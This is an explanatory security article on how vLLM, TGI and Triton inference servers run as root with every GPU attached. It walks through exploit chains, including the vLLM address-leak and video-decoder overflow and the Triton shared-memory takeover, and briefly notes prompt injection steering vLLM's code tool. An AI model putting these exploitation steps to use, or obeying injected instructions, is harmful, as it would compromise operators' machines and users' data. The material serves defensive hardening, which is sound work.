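# Privilege Escalation in LLM Inference Servers: vLLM, TGI and Triton on GPU Machines

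## What is an LLM inference server, and what does privilege mean on a GPU machine?

An LLM inference server is software that loads a trained large language model (LLM) onto one or more graphics processors (GPUs) and uses it to answer requests sent over a network. Chatbot web pages and coding tools usually send requests to such a server instead of running the model themselves. Well-known examples are vLLM, an open-source project; Text Generation Inference (TGI), from the model-sharing company Hugging Face; and Triton, from the GPU maker NVIDIA.

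LLM inference servers often run in a container as root (the administrator account), with every GPU on the machine attached. A flaw in one of them can therefore affect much more than the model. How much more depends on the server's privilege, meaning what the operating system lets it read, change and run. On a GPU machine, privilege depends on the user account, the container's restrictions, and the files through which programs reach the GPU's driver.

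### The path of a request

vLLM runs as several cooperating processes. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, an API server handles web requests, an engine core does the scheduling, and each GPU has a GPU worker, the process that holds the model weights and runs the computations. A model spread over four GPUs thus needs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers.

A request is an ordinary web message that names a model and contains a prompt and some settings, such as the maximum length of the answer. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the code as of August 2025. The API server first converts the prompt into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. It also loads any image the user attached, so this process handles outsiders' data in its rawest form. It then passes the tokens and settings to the engine core through a socket, a channel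 for messages between processes.

The engine core queues the request and works in rounds. Each round, its scheduler picks which requests to advance and reserves space for them in the KV cache, the GPU memory where the server keeps intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. The cache is divided into blocks that hold 16 tokens each by default, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks. The engine core then sends the work to the GPU workers, which run the model over the whole prompt and produce one new token. Later rounds normally add one token each until the answer ends or reaches its limit. The API server sends the text back.

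For speed, a worker joins the tokens of all current requests into one long sequence, and only position numbers and masks keep one user's text from influencing another's. The operating system does not enforce this separation. When a request finishes, its cache blocks return to the pool with their contents intact, because a later prompt with the same opening can reuse them. As Gordic explains, the server also stores the token numbers for each complete block. Code that gets into the server can therefore read the text of current users and of some whose requests have finished. Splitting the server into processes does little to prevent this, since the processes normally run under one user account in one container. The vLLM project gives throughput and separation of concerns, not security, as its reasons for the split.

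TGI also serves LLMs. Hugging Face's *Text Generation Inference Architecture* describes it as a router, which takes requests and groups them into batches, and a model server, which may run on a different machine. Hugging Face's *Introducing multi-backends (TRT-LLM, vLLM) support for Text Generation Inference* (2025) explains that the router is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out many memory errors, while the model code is in Python. Triton, which NVIDIA now calls Dynamo-Triton, serves models from many frameworks, not only LLMs. NVIDIA's *Triton Architecture* describes how the server reads models from a directory tree called the model repository. It routes each request to the scheduler for the requested model and then to a backend, a module that runs models of that type.

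Hugging Face's *Text Generation Inference* page lists TGI as being in maintenance mode and recommends vLLM and SGLang, another open-source server, instead. Spheron's *Migrate from Hugging Face TGI to vLLM or SGLang on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that the code repository was archived on 21 March 2026 and that even bug fixes then stopped. Spheron rents out GPUs and stands to gain from migrations, but the *text-generation-inference* entry in the software directory Enterprise DNA also lists the repository as archived, with a last release in December 2025. Anyone still running TGI is therefore unlikely to get an official patch for the next flaw.

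### What a container restricts and what it shares

A container is a group of processes that run on the host under restrictions. The host is the physical or virtual machine underneath, with its kernel: the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Every process on the host uses the same kernel, whether it runs inside a container or not. (A virtual machine has a kernel of its own, which is the main reason it isolates better.)

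The most basic restriction is the namespace, which gives a group of processes its own view of the system. According to Docker, whose software is commonly used to run containers, a process in one container cannot see processes in another container or on the host, and each container has its own network interfaces. The operator can weaken this isolation, for example by having Docker mount the host's entire file system in a container with full write access.

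Capabilities restrict what root can do. On traditional Unix systems, a process with user ID 0 (root) bypassed all of the kernel's permission checks, and every other process was subject to them. Linux now divides root's authority into capabilities that an administrator can grant or remove individually. Those listed in the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* include CAP_SYS_MODULE, which allows loading code into the kernel, and CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which allows reading the memory of arbitrary processes. The broadest is CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which *capabilities(7)* says can "plausibly be called" the new root. It covers mounting file systems, administering many device drivers and dozens of other operations.

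Docker starts containers with a short list of capabilities and withholds the rest, including the three above, so root in a container is much weaker than root on the host. It can still override file permissions, change the owners of files and switch to other user accounts, but only within what the container can reach. It also has the same user ID as root on the host, 0. Docker can map this ID to an unprivileged one on the host, but this feature is off by default. Without the mapping, if a root process in the container gets around the other restrictions, it will have the owner's access to the host's root-owned files.

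Seccomp, short for secure computing mode, filters system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel, such as to open a file or create a process. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls, and Docker describes it as "moderately protective". The filter blocks the calls for io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because attackers could use flaws in it to break out of containers. A more recent rule blocks one type of socket because a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface (CVE-2026-31431) allowed privilege escalation inside containers. Hosts with older versions of Docker don't have this rule.

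Container isolation depends on the host kernel working correctly, because namespaces, capabilities and seccomp are all kernel features. Every system call that seccomp allows runs kernel code that the container shares with the host. Docker lists as a primary risk that a container's default capabilities and mounts may isolate it incompletely, either on their own or in combination with a kernel vulnerability.

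### How a program reaches the GPU

An inference server uses more kernel code than an ordinary web application because it needs the GPU driver. The model code, usually written with the Python library PyTorch, calls NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which run as ordinary code inside the server's processes. These libraries open a device file, a file system entry that represents a piece of hardware, and send commands through it. The kernel passes the commands to the GPU driver, which runs with full kernel privileges, allocates GPU memory and sets up the hardware.

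A helper program loads NVIDIA's driver into the kernel and creates a device file for each GPU, such as /dev/nvidia0 and /dev/nvidia1 (Ritger, 2013, *nvidia-modprobe*). Like other files, these have owners and permissions. According to an old note from Debian, a Linux distribution, users need write access to the device file and can get it by joining a certain user group. Permissions can differ from file to file. In an example from NVIDIA's *Device Nodes and Capabilities*, only root can read the file that controls how a GPU is partitioned, while any user can read the one for monitoring.

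So any process that can open the file can send commands to the driver, even if it isn't running as root. Taking root away from an inference server is worth doing for other reasons, but it doesn't stop the server from sending those commands.

A container does not change this much. Its image, the package of files it starts from, includes CUDA libraries, but the container uses the host's kernel and driver. According to vLLM's *Using Docker*, images built for CUDA 13 normally need driver version 580 or newer on the host, and a newer Ubuntu inside the container does not change the driver's kernel requirements. At startup, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the device files and the libraries that match the host's driver. For AMD GPUs, the launch command passes in the device files by name.

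From then on, any code in the container that can open those files can send commands to a driver in the host's kernel. Docker's default seccomp filter does little to prevent this. The commands go through ioctl, a general-purpose system call that many programs need, and a seccomp filter cannot inspect the data in memory that the call points to. Blocking ioctl entirely would cut the server off from its GPU. An operator can attach fewer GPUs or put another layer between the container and the driver, but a container that uses the GPU directly must be able to reach the driver.

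### Privilege escalation as a sequence of positions

Privilege escalation means gaining powers beyond those first granted or obtained. For an inference server it helps to picture a sequence of positions, each with powers that the one before it lacks:

1. Sender of requests. An outsider chooses the prompt, the attachments and the settings, and receives the answer. Heavy use may slow the server down, but the server's files and other users' text are out of reach unless a flaw exposes them.
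2. Code in the server process. The attacker now runs programs of their own on the machine, typically through remote code execution, a flaw that makes this possible over the network. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* describes what code in a model repository can use, and the same goes for an intruder's code: the files, credentials and network access available to the process. In practice this includes the model weights, users' prompts and the GPU driver.
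3. Root in the container. The attacker can also read and alter files that belong to other accounts in the container, replace the server's own programs, and use whatever capabilities the container retains.
4. Root on the host. Getting here from inside a container is a container escape. The attacker can now read the files and memory of every container on the machine, load code into the kernel and use GPUs that the original container never had.
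5. Control of other tenants' machines or of the cluster. Tenants are customers or teams that share the same machines. Large operators run containers across many hosts with a system such as Kubernetes, and each host holds credentials for communicating with it. If those credentials allow too much, or if the attacker finds passwords for other systems on the host, control spreads to machines that never ran the vulnerable server.

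Few attacks go through all of these in order. If the server already runs as root, an attacker's code has root in the container as soon as it runs. A flaw in the GPU driver can let an ordinary process reach the host directly. An attacker may not need the host at all, because containers in Kubernetes may hold an access token for the cluster. If that token has broad permissions, code in the server process can use it without escaping the container. For this reason NVIDIA recommends giving Triton a Kubernetes account with the fewest possible permissions. This follows the principle of least privilege, which says that a process should get only the permissions it needs.

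Attackers also start with different kinds of access. Someone who writes a malicious model file may never send a request, because the file's code runs when the server loads the model. A tenant may legitimately have root in a rented container from the start.

### Reading CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

Most publicly known flaws in widely used software have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2026-31431 for the kernel flaw above. The first number is the year someone reserved the identifier or made the flaw public, which may be later than the year of discovery. The second is a serial number and does not indicate severity. Risky settings, such as running a server as root, often have no identifier.

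The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Versions 3 and 4 label scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and scores of 9.0 or above as critical. Advisories normally quote the base score, which combines how an attacker reaches the flaw with how much damage follows. Under version 3.1, a flaw scores 9.8 if anyone on the network can easily exploit it, without an account, to take complete control of the affected software. If the attacker must already have an ordinary account on the machine, a flaw that does the same damage scores 7.8, or 8.8 if the damage also crosses a security boundary, as in a container escape.

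The score of 7.8 applies to an attacker who already has a foothold, which a 9.8 flaw in the inference server may provide. CVSS normally scores each flaw separately, so neither score measures the two combined. The base score also doesn't account for details of the particular installation, such as whether the vulnerable port faces the internet or whether anyone uses the affected feature.

A CVSS score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. Criminals may exploit a medium-severity flaw every day and never use a critical one in an obscure feature. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, publishes a separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

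## Why do inference servers run as root with every GPU attached?

The phrase "root access to the GPU" can refer to three settings. The inference server may run as user ID 0 inside its container. Its operator may launch the container with weaker restrictions than Docker's defaults, for example without the seccomp filter. And the container may get every GPU on the machine, whether or not the model needs them.

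An operator can run the server as root, attach every GPU or remove Docker's restrictions without doing the other two. NVIDIA's introductory command for Triton runs the server as root but attaches only one GPU and keeps Docker's restrictions. One of vLLM's commands attaches every GPU to a server that runs under an ordinary account. Another vLLM command, for Intel GPUs, attaches every GPU, removes nearly all of Docker's restrictions and apparently runs the server as root.

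The settings affect one another. Root receives any capabilities the operator adds at launch, but a process under an ordinary account starts without them (though it may gain them by running one of the few programs that always run with root's rights). Turning off seccomp, however, exposes more of the kernel to every account in the container.

### Does an NVIDIA GPU need root?

A program doesn't need to run as root to use an NVIDIA GPU. It needs permission to open the GPU's device files, which every account has by default. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 7. Frequently Asked Questions*, part of the manual for an old driver (version 270.29), the driver creates these files owned by root with mode 0666, which lets anyone read and write them. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Devices permission reset*, lists the same permissions on a machine with driver 440. It describes an attempt to close the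 files to ordinary accounts, after which a restart opened them again.

Some Linux distributions are stricter. Gentoo's settings for the much newer driver 595, in *nvidia 595*, limit the device files to root and a group called video, so an ordinary account has to join that group but doesn't have to be root. Gentoo warns administrators to add only people they trust, because members may be able to "crash, compromise, or irreparably damage the machine". This risk comes from access to the driver, which a server keeps after it gives up root.

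Loading the driver and, under NVIDIA's default settings, dividing a GPU into hardware partitions both require root. An administrator does both on the host before the server starts, so the server doesn't need root for either.

TheDuyIT (2026), in *[Docker] Non-root support for vllm-openai; add opt-in vllm-openai-nonroot target*, proposed a change to vLLM's container image and tested it by serving a model with two billion parameters. The server started and accepted requests under user ID 2000 with one of the machine's GPUs attached. It also worked under an arbitrary user ID, 12345.

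### What the documented commands grant

vLLM states outright that its image for NVIDIA GPUs runs as root, "for backward compatibility". Its commands for AMD and Intel GPUs place the model cache under /root, the root account's home directory, which implies the same user.

TGI's images appear to run as root by default, judging by their Dockerfiles, the recipes from which Docker builds images. A copy of Hugging Face's Dockerfile from about 2024 has no USER line in its final stage, and Docker runs a container as root when nobody has specified a user. *Dockerfile intel*, for a later TGI image, explicitly sets the user to root in its GPU version and never changes it. A third file, *gradio_together_tgi / Dockerfile*, builds on the official TGI image and begins by installing system packages, which would fail if that image set an ordinary user.

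Triton's image contains an account named triton-server, but NVIDIA leaves it to the operator to select that account at launch. The clearest evidence that the image runs as root by default comes from Minimus, a vendor of hardened images, whose *Triton Inference Server Overview* says the company's own Triton image runs as root to match NVIDIA's public one.

The table compares the launch commands that the three projects publish. TGI on AMD GPUs appears twice because AMD's *LLM inference frameworks* (2026) gives a different command from Hugging Face's.

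| Server and GPU | Default user | GPUs attached | Shared memory | Capabilities | Seccomp filter | Privileged mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM on NVIDIA | Root | All | The host's | Docker's default | On | No |
| vLLM on AMD | Probably root | All | The host's | Default plus SYS_PTRACE | Off | No |
| vLLM on Intel | Probably root | All | The host's | All | Off | Yes |
| TGI on NVIDIA | Root | All | Private, 1 GB | Docker's default | On | No |
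| TGI on AMD, command from Hugging Face | Probably root | All | Private, 1 GB | Docker's default | On | No |
| TGI on AMD, command from AMD | Probably root | All | The host's | Default plus SYS_PTRACE | Off | No |
| Triton on NVIDIA | Root | One | Private, default size | Docker's default | On | No |

The flag `--gpus all` makes the NVIDIA Container Toolkit add every GPU's device files to the container. The AMD and Intel commands pass in `/dev/dri`, which contains device files for all the machine's GPUs. Either way, code in the container can run programs on any GPU and fill its memory, even one that somebody else's job is using.

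With `--ipc=host`, the container uses the host's namespace for inter-process communication (IPC) instead of a private one. It then shares /dev/shm, where Linux keeps shared memory, with the host and every other container launched with this flag. File permissions still apply there, but they do little against root in the container unless Docker remaps its user ID. An intruder with root could read or alter data that unrelated programs are exchanging.

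The flag `--cap-add=SYS_PTRACE` lets a process access other processes' memory, a capability Docker normally withholds. In these commands, it applies only to processes inside the container, so it adds fairly little when the container runs a single server whose processes all use the same account.

Turning off seccomp matters more because it lets the container reach more of the kernel's code, and a flaw in that code may let an attacker escape to the host. Many of the system calls that Docker's filter blocks would still fail without a matching capability.

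Privileged mode weakens a container's isolation more than all the other flags. With it set, Docker grants the container every capability, turns off seccomp and its other security profiles, and adds all of the host's devices, including disks. An intruder with root in the container can then load code into the host's kernel or change the host's files through the disk's device file, without needing a flaw in the container software or the driver.

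The Intel command and AMD's guide also use `--network=host`, which puts every port that the server opens directly on the host's network.

### Splitting a model over several GPUs

The best argument for attaching many GPUs is that large models don't fit on one. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, not counting the KV cache, while many data-center GPUs have 80 GB. The server therefore divides the model's calculations among several GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism, and each worker needs access to its own GPU. If one model runs across all eight GPUs in a machine, `--gpus all` grants exactly the GPU access the server needs.

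The models in the documented examples would each fit on a single data-center GPU with plenty of memory to spare. vLLM's command loads a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which takes a little over 1 GB. Hugging Face's example for TGI loads one with 7 billion, which takes about 14 GB.

vLLM doesn't spread out over the attached GPUs by itself, either. In AMD's guide, the basic command runs the model on one GPU, and the operator has to add a setting to use two. The remaining GPUs do nothing for the model, but an intruder could still use them. The appeal of `all` is that the same line works on a workstation with one GPU and on a server with eight, which is useful in a tutorial and a poor reason in production.

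AMD's guide also covers running two vLLM servers in one container that has every GPU. An environment variable, ROCR_VISIBLE_DEVICES, assigns GPUs 0 and 1 to one server and 2 and 3 to the other. AMD describes this as isolating the servers from each other, but it only keeps well-behaved programs apart. AMD's software reads the variable when a program starts, and any program can start another with a different value. To enforce the division, the operator would have to use separate containers and give each one only its own device files.

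Tensor parallelism doesn't require running as root. The workers open device files and exchange data through shared memory, and ordinary accounts can do both. TheDuyIT's published tests each ran with one GPU attached, so they don't demonstrate the multi-GPU case, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the user ID.

### Shared memory between workers

Processes that run one model together have to exchange a lot of data. PyTorch and NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs, do some of this through shared memory, which several processes can read and write. Hugging Face explains that NCCL may fall back on the host's memory when the GPUs cannot reach each other directly over NVLink or the PCI bus. Docker gives a container 64 MB of shared memory by default, which is often too little, and workers can crash when it runs out.

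So the need is real, at least for some multi-GPU machines. But `--ipc=host` is only one way to meet it. The flag `--shm-size` gives the container a larger region of its own, which no other container can see. vLLM accepts either flag, though its main launch commands for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs all use `--ipc=host`. (Its guide describes both as access to the host's shared memory, which is misleading: only `--ipc=host` opens the region that the host's other programs use.)

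The private shared-memory region is enough for TGI, a server of the same kind. Hugging Face's Docker commands set its size to 1 GB. Kubernetes doesn't have the Docker flag that sets this size, so Hugging Face recommends mounting a memory-backed volume of 1 GB at /dev/shm. An operator can also tell NCCL not to use shared memory, with some loss of speed.

With `--ipc=host`, operators don't have to choose a shared memory size. vLLM's guide already included the flag in version 0.8.0, along with `--gpus all` and the cache under /root. AMD's command for TGI uses `--ipc=host` and also requests 256 GB of private shared memory, which has no effect because a container that uses the host's shared memory has no private region to enlarge. Somebody probably merged two sets of instructions without checking whether both were necessary.

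Triton's quickstart, by contrast, has dropped some of its flags. NVIDIA's quickstart for version 2.3.0 set the shared memory to 1 GB and raised two limits on memory use. A later quickstart serves the same kind of example repository without any of these flags. Real workloads may still need more shared memory than the example, but an operator can add it when needed.

### Files under /root and compilation at startup

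Until 2026, vLLM's image often failed unless it was run as root. The failures were caused by where the image kept its files and had nothing to do with the GPU.

SorenDreano (2026), in *openshift-compatibility*, describes the problem on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, which runs containers under arbitrary user IDs without root's powers. vLLM and the libraries it uses try to write caches and settings into the home directory. Under an arbitrary user ID that directory may not exist, or the server may lack permission to write there. SorenDreano's proposed fix redirects nine separate settings to a directory that the server can write to. These cover downloaded models, vLLM's own cache and the caches of several compilers. (One of the compilers is also called Triton, and it has no connection with NVIDIA's server.)

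TheDuyIT found that the installer had also put the Python interpreter under /root, where other accounts could not read it, and moved it to a shared directory. The same change, which the vLLM project merged on 25 May 2026, added an ordinary account with a writable home directory. Similarly, the older vLLM versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 had to load a communication library from inside root's home directory, according to vLLM.

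Compiling at startup has a similar requirement. vLLM uses PyTorch's compiler to produce GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU. They are unrelated to the operating system's kernel, and compiling them does not change the host. The compiler needs somewhere to write its output, by default a cache directory in the server's home directory, which for root is /root/.cache/vllm. A new container starts with an empty cache and has to compile everything again, so the vLLM project suggests keeping the directory on a persistent volume. An ordinary account can do all this in its own home directory.

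TGI has less reason to depend on root's home directory because its image keeps models in /data, which an administrator can assign to any account. It listens on port 80, and Linux traditionally reserves ports below 1024 for root, which was once a common reason to run web servers as root. But current versions of Docker lift that restriction inside containers with their own network, and an operator can always choose a higher port.

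### The extra flags for AMD and Intel GPUs

vLLM doesn't explain why its AMD commands turn off seccomp and add SYS_PTRACE. There are plausible reasons. Docker's default filter restricts some calls that control where in a large machine's memory a program's data goes, and these can affect speed. SYS_PTRACE is useful for debugging, and some communication libraries use related calls to copy data directly between processes.

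Neither flag appears to be a general requirement. Hugging Face's documented TGI command for AMD's Instinct MI210 and MI250 passes in the two device paths, sets the shared memory size and leaves everything else at Docker's defaults. This doesn't prove that every AMD installation can do without the flags, because TGI and vLLM are different programs and newer GPUs may behave differently, but anyone who wants to keep the flags should have to show that they are needed.

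The flags may well have come from development work. vLLM's guide has one AMD command for running the server and another for opening an interactive development session, and both contain the same two flags. In AMD's guide, too, the user first opens a shell in the container and then launches the server by hand. SYS_PTRACE is useful to a developer who needs a debugger, but a server that answers strangers' requests normally has no use for it, and there the flag mostly helps an intruder.

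Privileged mode in the Intel command is harder to justify. vLLM gives no reason for this either, and the command already passes in the GPU's device files by name, so it doesn't need privileged mode to access them. Privileged mode also exposes every other device on the host. Some feature of Intel's software may need an extra permission, for instance to share memory between GPUs, but the operator could grant that permission alone. Operators should be more reluctant to copy this command than any other in the table, because an attacker who exploited a flaw in the server would face few remaining barriers to controlling the host.

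### Why the defaults stay

With the files out of /root, vLLM could have made the ordinary account the default. TheDuyIT kept root as the default so that existing launch commands, Kubernetes configurations and images built on vLLM's image would still work unchanged.

Changing the default account from root could break existing installations. A server that has been running as root has a cache full of root-owned files. If an update switched it to another account, it might be unable to write to that cache and fail to restart. Other people's images that install extra packages on top of vLLM's would also stop building. But keeping the default means that newcomers, who have no old cache to protect, also get root when they copy the first command in the guide. They have to read further to find the alternative.

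The containers of OpenVINO Model Server, a comparable server for Intel hardware, start by default under an ordinary account with user ID 5000 rather than root, according to OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*. An operator may have to change the account before the server can read model files with restricted permissions, but a mistake there produces an error message at startup. A server that defaults to root starts without an error, so the operator may never notice the extra privilege.

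TGI's defaults are unlikely to change now that Hugging Face has archived its repository, so anyone who keeps running TGI has to change them themselves. The change can be small. For example, *gradio_together_tgi / Dockerfile* installs its packages as root, moves the server to port 3000, gives /data to an ordinary account and then switches to that account.

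## How can a request to the server run an attacker's code?

vLLM, TGI and Triton treat the prompt, attachments and settings in a request as data, not as commands for the machine. A request can therefore run an attacker's code only if the software that handles it has a flaw, or if the operator has turned on a feature that runs code. In the main cases below, the flaws are in the software around the model, such as the code that opens videos or passes data between processes, so the attacker doesn't need to trick the model.

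### Who can send a request

By default, all three servers answer anyone who can reach their port. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), which carries the text of a vLLM advisory, states that a default vLLM installation has no authentication. OSV's *GHSA-j7x9-7j54-2v3h* (2026), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, describes TGI's default deployment the same way. Triton's authentication is optional for most routes and off by default, according to the security firm Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)*. (A route is an address on the server that leads to one particular function.)

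Many operators put the server behind a firewall or an application with user accounts, so strangers can't connect to it directly. But if the application forwards its users' images and videos to the server, anyone with an account can still send a malicious one.

vLLM has a setting, `--api-key`, that makes clients include a secret key with their requests. It covers less than its name suggests. According to vLLM's *Security*, the server asks for the key only on routes that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. Several functions have a second route outside those prefixes, and some have no protected route at all:

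| Function | Route that requires the key | Route that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | `/v1/chat/completions` | `/invocations` |
| Scoring texts | `/v1/score` | `/score` |
| Reranking search results | `/v1/rerank` | `/rerank` |
| Pausing the server | None | `/pause` |
| Updating the model's weights | None | `/update_weights` |

Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, tested the authentication code from vLLM 0.33.0 on 9 November 2026. The code refused a request to `/v1/chat/completions` without the API key but let the same request through to `/invocations`. The test machine had no GPU, so Chaudary placed the code in front of stand-in routes that returned a fixed text. The test therefore shows which requests the key check lets through, but not how a complete server would respond. A complete server would very likely answer the request to `/invocations`, though, because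 vLLM's own guide warns that this route gives unauthenticated access to the same functions as the protected routes.

The `/invocations` route exists for compatibility with SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting models. An older version of vLLM's guide described the key as protecting only `/v1` routes and listed `/inference/v1/generate` as open. vLLM has since extended the check to that route but left `/invocations` open, probably because requiring a key there would break existing SageMaker installations.

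Until version 0.22.0, an attacker could also reach vLLM's protected routes without the key. Each web request contains a path, which identifies the route, and a Host header, which names the website. Starlette, the Python web framework that vLLM uses, chose the route from the original path. It also combined the path and the Host header into a full address, and vLLM's key check took the path from that address. An attacker could put certain characters in the Host header to make the two paths differ, so that the request went to a protected route but the check read an unprotected path.

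The security firm X41 found this flaw, CVE-2026-48746, while auditing the source code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores it 9.1 and lists every version from 0.3.0 as affected. Servers behind a standards-conforming web server such as nginx were safe, according to Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of the project's advisory.

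CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It added a flaw in the Starlette framework on 2 September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Forkast identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-48710 and notes that vLLM is built on Starlette. The listing confirms attacks on some software that uses Starlette, but it doesn't establish whether vLLM was attacked.

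vLLM's main recommendation is a reverse proxy, a separate web server that receives all requests and forwards only those for approved routes. When Chaudary put nginx in front of the test setup with such a list, the unauthenticated requests to `/invocations` got a "not found" error. An operator who uses vLLM's key should do this too. It doesn't help against a malicious file that arrives on an approved route, however, because the proxy normally checks where a request is going and not whether the attached video is safe to open.

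### Features that run code on request

A few optional features of vLLM let a request run code without exploiting a flaw. If the operator sets `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1`, the server opens a debugging route, `/collective_rpc`, that lets a caller run any method of the engine. This route doesn't require the API key either. The vLLM project calls it "extremely dangerous" and tells operators never to enable it in production.

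Another option, `--tool-server demo`, gives the model a Python interpreter. The model writes a program, and a separate package runs it in its own Docker container. Anyone who writes the prompt can influence that program. So can anyone who puts instructions in a web page that the model reads, if the model follows them (prompt injection).

The extra container keeps this code out of the inference server's own processes, but vLLM warns that the container has network access by default. Code inside it may be able to reach internal services and the cloud provider's metadata service, which often provides credentials. It may also reach the server's internal ports, which have weaknesses of their own. Both features are off unless the operator turns them on, and neither has a CVE identifier for its intended behavior, so a vulnerability scanner may well miss them.

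### How an image and a video could take over vLLM

CVE-2026-22778 let an outsider run commands on a vLLM server by sending it a broken image and a link to a malicious video. The attack combined a flaw that revealed where the program's data was in memory with another that let the attacker overwrite some of that data. The vulnerability affected versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 and has a severity score of 9.8.

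The first flaw was in an error message. vLLM opens images with PIL, the Python Imaging Library. When PIL can't recognize a file, it raises an error that describes the object it was trying to read, and Python's standard description includes the object's memory address. vLLM sent the whole message back to the client, so an attacker could use the address to get around address space layout randomization (ASLR).

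ASLR is a defense against attackers who can already corrupt a program's memory. Such an attacker usually wants the program to jump to useful code that is already loaded, for instance in the system's C library, and needs that code's address. With ASLR, the operating system loads the libraries at a different random position each time the program starts. An attacker who guesses the address wrong normally crashes the program instead of gaining control of it.

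According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the address leaked in the error message cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. Randomization moved both the image data and the C library, but the distance between them stayed fairly predictable, so an attacker who knew the position of one could narrow the other to a few possibilities.

At one attempt per second, trying 4 billion positions would take 136 years, while trying eight would take eight seconds. Real attempts would be slower, since a wrong guess may crash the server, which then has to reload the model. A restart also changes the addresses, so the attacker has to request a fresh leak, and each new attempt has about a one in eight chance of success. The chance of at least one success in eight such attempts is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%.

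An attacker can retry as many times as needed if the server restarts automatically after a crash, as many do, though an operator might notice several unexplained crashes in a row. Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, therefore overstates the case slightly when it calls the resulting attack deterministic.

The second flaw was in a video decoder. vLLM reads videos with OpenCV, an image-processing library that includes a copy of the media software FFmpeg. FFmpeg's decoder for the JPEG2000 format stores a picture's brightness and color in separate areas of memory, called buffers. The color buffers are smaller because color needs less detail. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that a JPEG2000 file can specify which channels hold brightness and color, and that the decoder followed this assignment without checking that the data would fit in the buffers.

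A malicious file could therefore send the brightness data to a color buffer. In Orca Security's example, a frame of 150 by 64 pixels has 9,600 bytes of brightness data and a color buffer of 2,400 bytes. The remaining 7,200 bytes overwrite whatever is next to the buffer. This is a heap overflow. The heap is the memory that a program allocates in pieces while it runs. The neighboring data may include a function pointer, which is the address of code that the program will call later. An attacker who uses information from the leak to choose a replacement address controls what runs when the program makes that call.

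Each flaw would have been much less serious alone. The leak only gave the attacker a number, and without that number the overflow would mostly have crashed the server. Together, they let the attacker run commands with all the rights of the server's process, which runs as root inside the container in vLLM's standard image.

According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, the attack also worked through `/invocations`, so an API key did not prevent it. An application in front of the server could have prevented the attack if it replaced vLLM's error messages with its own, because its users would then never have received the address.

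The vLLM project fixed both flaws in version 0.14.1 by removing memory addresses from the error messages and moving to a version of OpenCV with a repaired decoder. Only servers with a video model were vulnerable, and most language models don't accept video, so OX Security's claim that "millions" of servers were at risk is hard to support. OX Security cites more than 3 million downloads a month, but one server or automated test can account for many downloads.

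Some operators may have run a vulnerable version of vLLM because it came bundled with another product. NVD lists several affected Red Hat products, including Red Hat AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI. Red Hat was still adding fixes to the record in late June 2026, almost five months after the disclosure.

The fix for the error messages was also incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) reports that the project had applied it in four places in the code for OpenAI-style requests. Newer code, including the code for Anthropic-style requests, still sent unfiltered messages, so versions up to 0.23.0 leaked the same kind of address. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54236* lists 0.23.1rc0, a preliminary release, as the first fixed version.

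This second leak didn't bring back the full attack, because the decoder flaw was gone. But it would again have made the next memory error in any library vLLM used much easier to exploit. The project had filtered the message at each place where it knew of a leak, an approach that fails when someone adds a new route and forgets the filter.

When the vLLM project disclosed CVE-2026-22778 on 2 February 2026, Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks using it, and CISA's catalog didn't include it. Orca Security expected attempts soon because the advisory contained enough detail to reproduce the attack. For the later leak, CISA recorded in June 2026 that a proof of concept existed, which isn't evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

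### How Triton accepted its own private memory from a stranger

In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found a way to take over Triton that also began with an error message. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes the attack, which chains three vulnerabilities: CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334.

The flaws were in Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python. Some other backends use it internally, so an operator can depend on it without having chosen it. The backend consists of a C++ component and a separate process that runs the model's code. They exchange data and internal messages through a region of shared memory under /dev/shm, which both find by its long random name.

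Wiz first found that an unusually large request could make the backend fail while enlarging this region. The error message returned to the client contained the region's full name, which an attacker could not otherwise have guessed because, judging by its format, it includes 122 random bits.

An outsider who knew the name of the backend's private region could access it through Triton's public shared-memory feature. This feature lets a program on the same machine place its input in shared memory and give Triton the region's name. Triton then reads the input and writes the result there, which avoids sending large amounts of data over the network. Triton did not check whether the named region belonged to the client, so an attacker could register the backend's private region as their own.

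From then on, the attacker could access the private region through ordinary inference requests. Triton read from the region when a request used it for input and wrote to it when a request used it for output. The attacker could do this remotely because Triton itself opened the memory. Security researchers call this pattern a confused deputy: a program with legitimate access uses it for somebody who has none.

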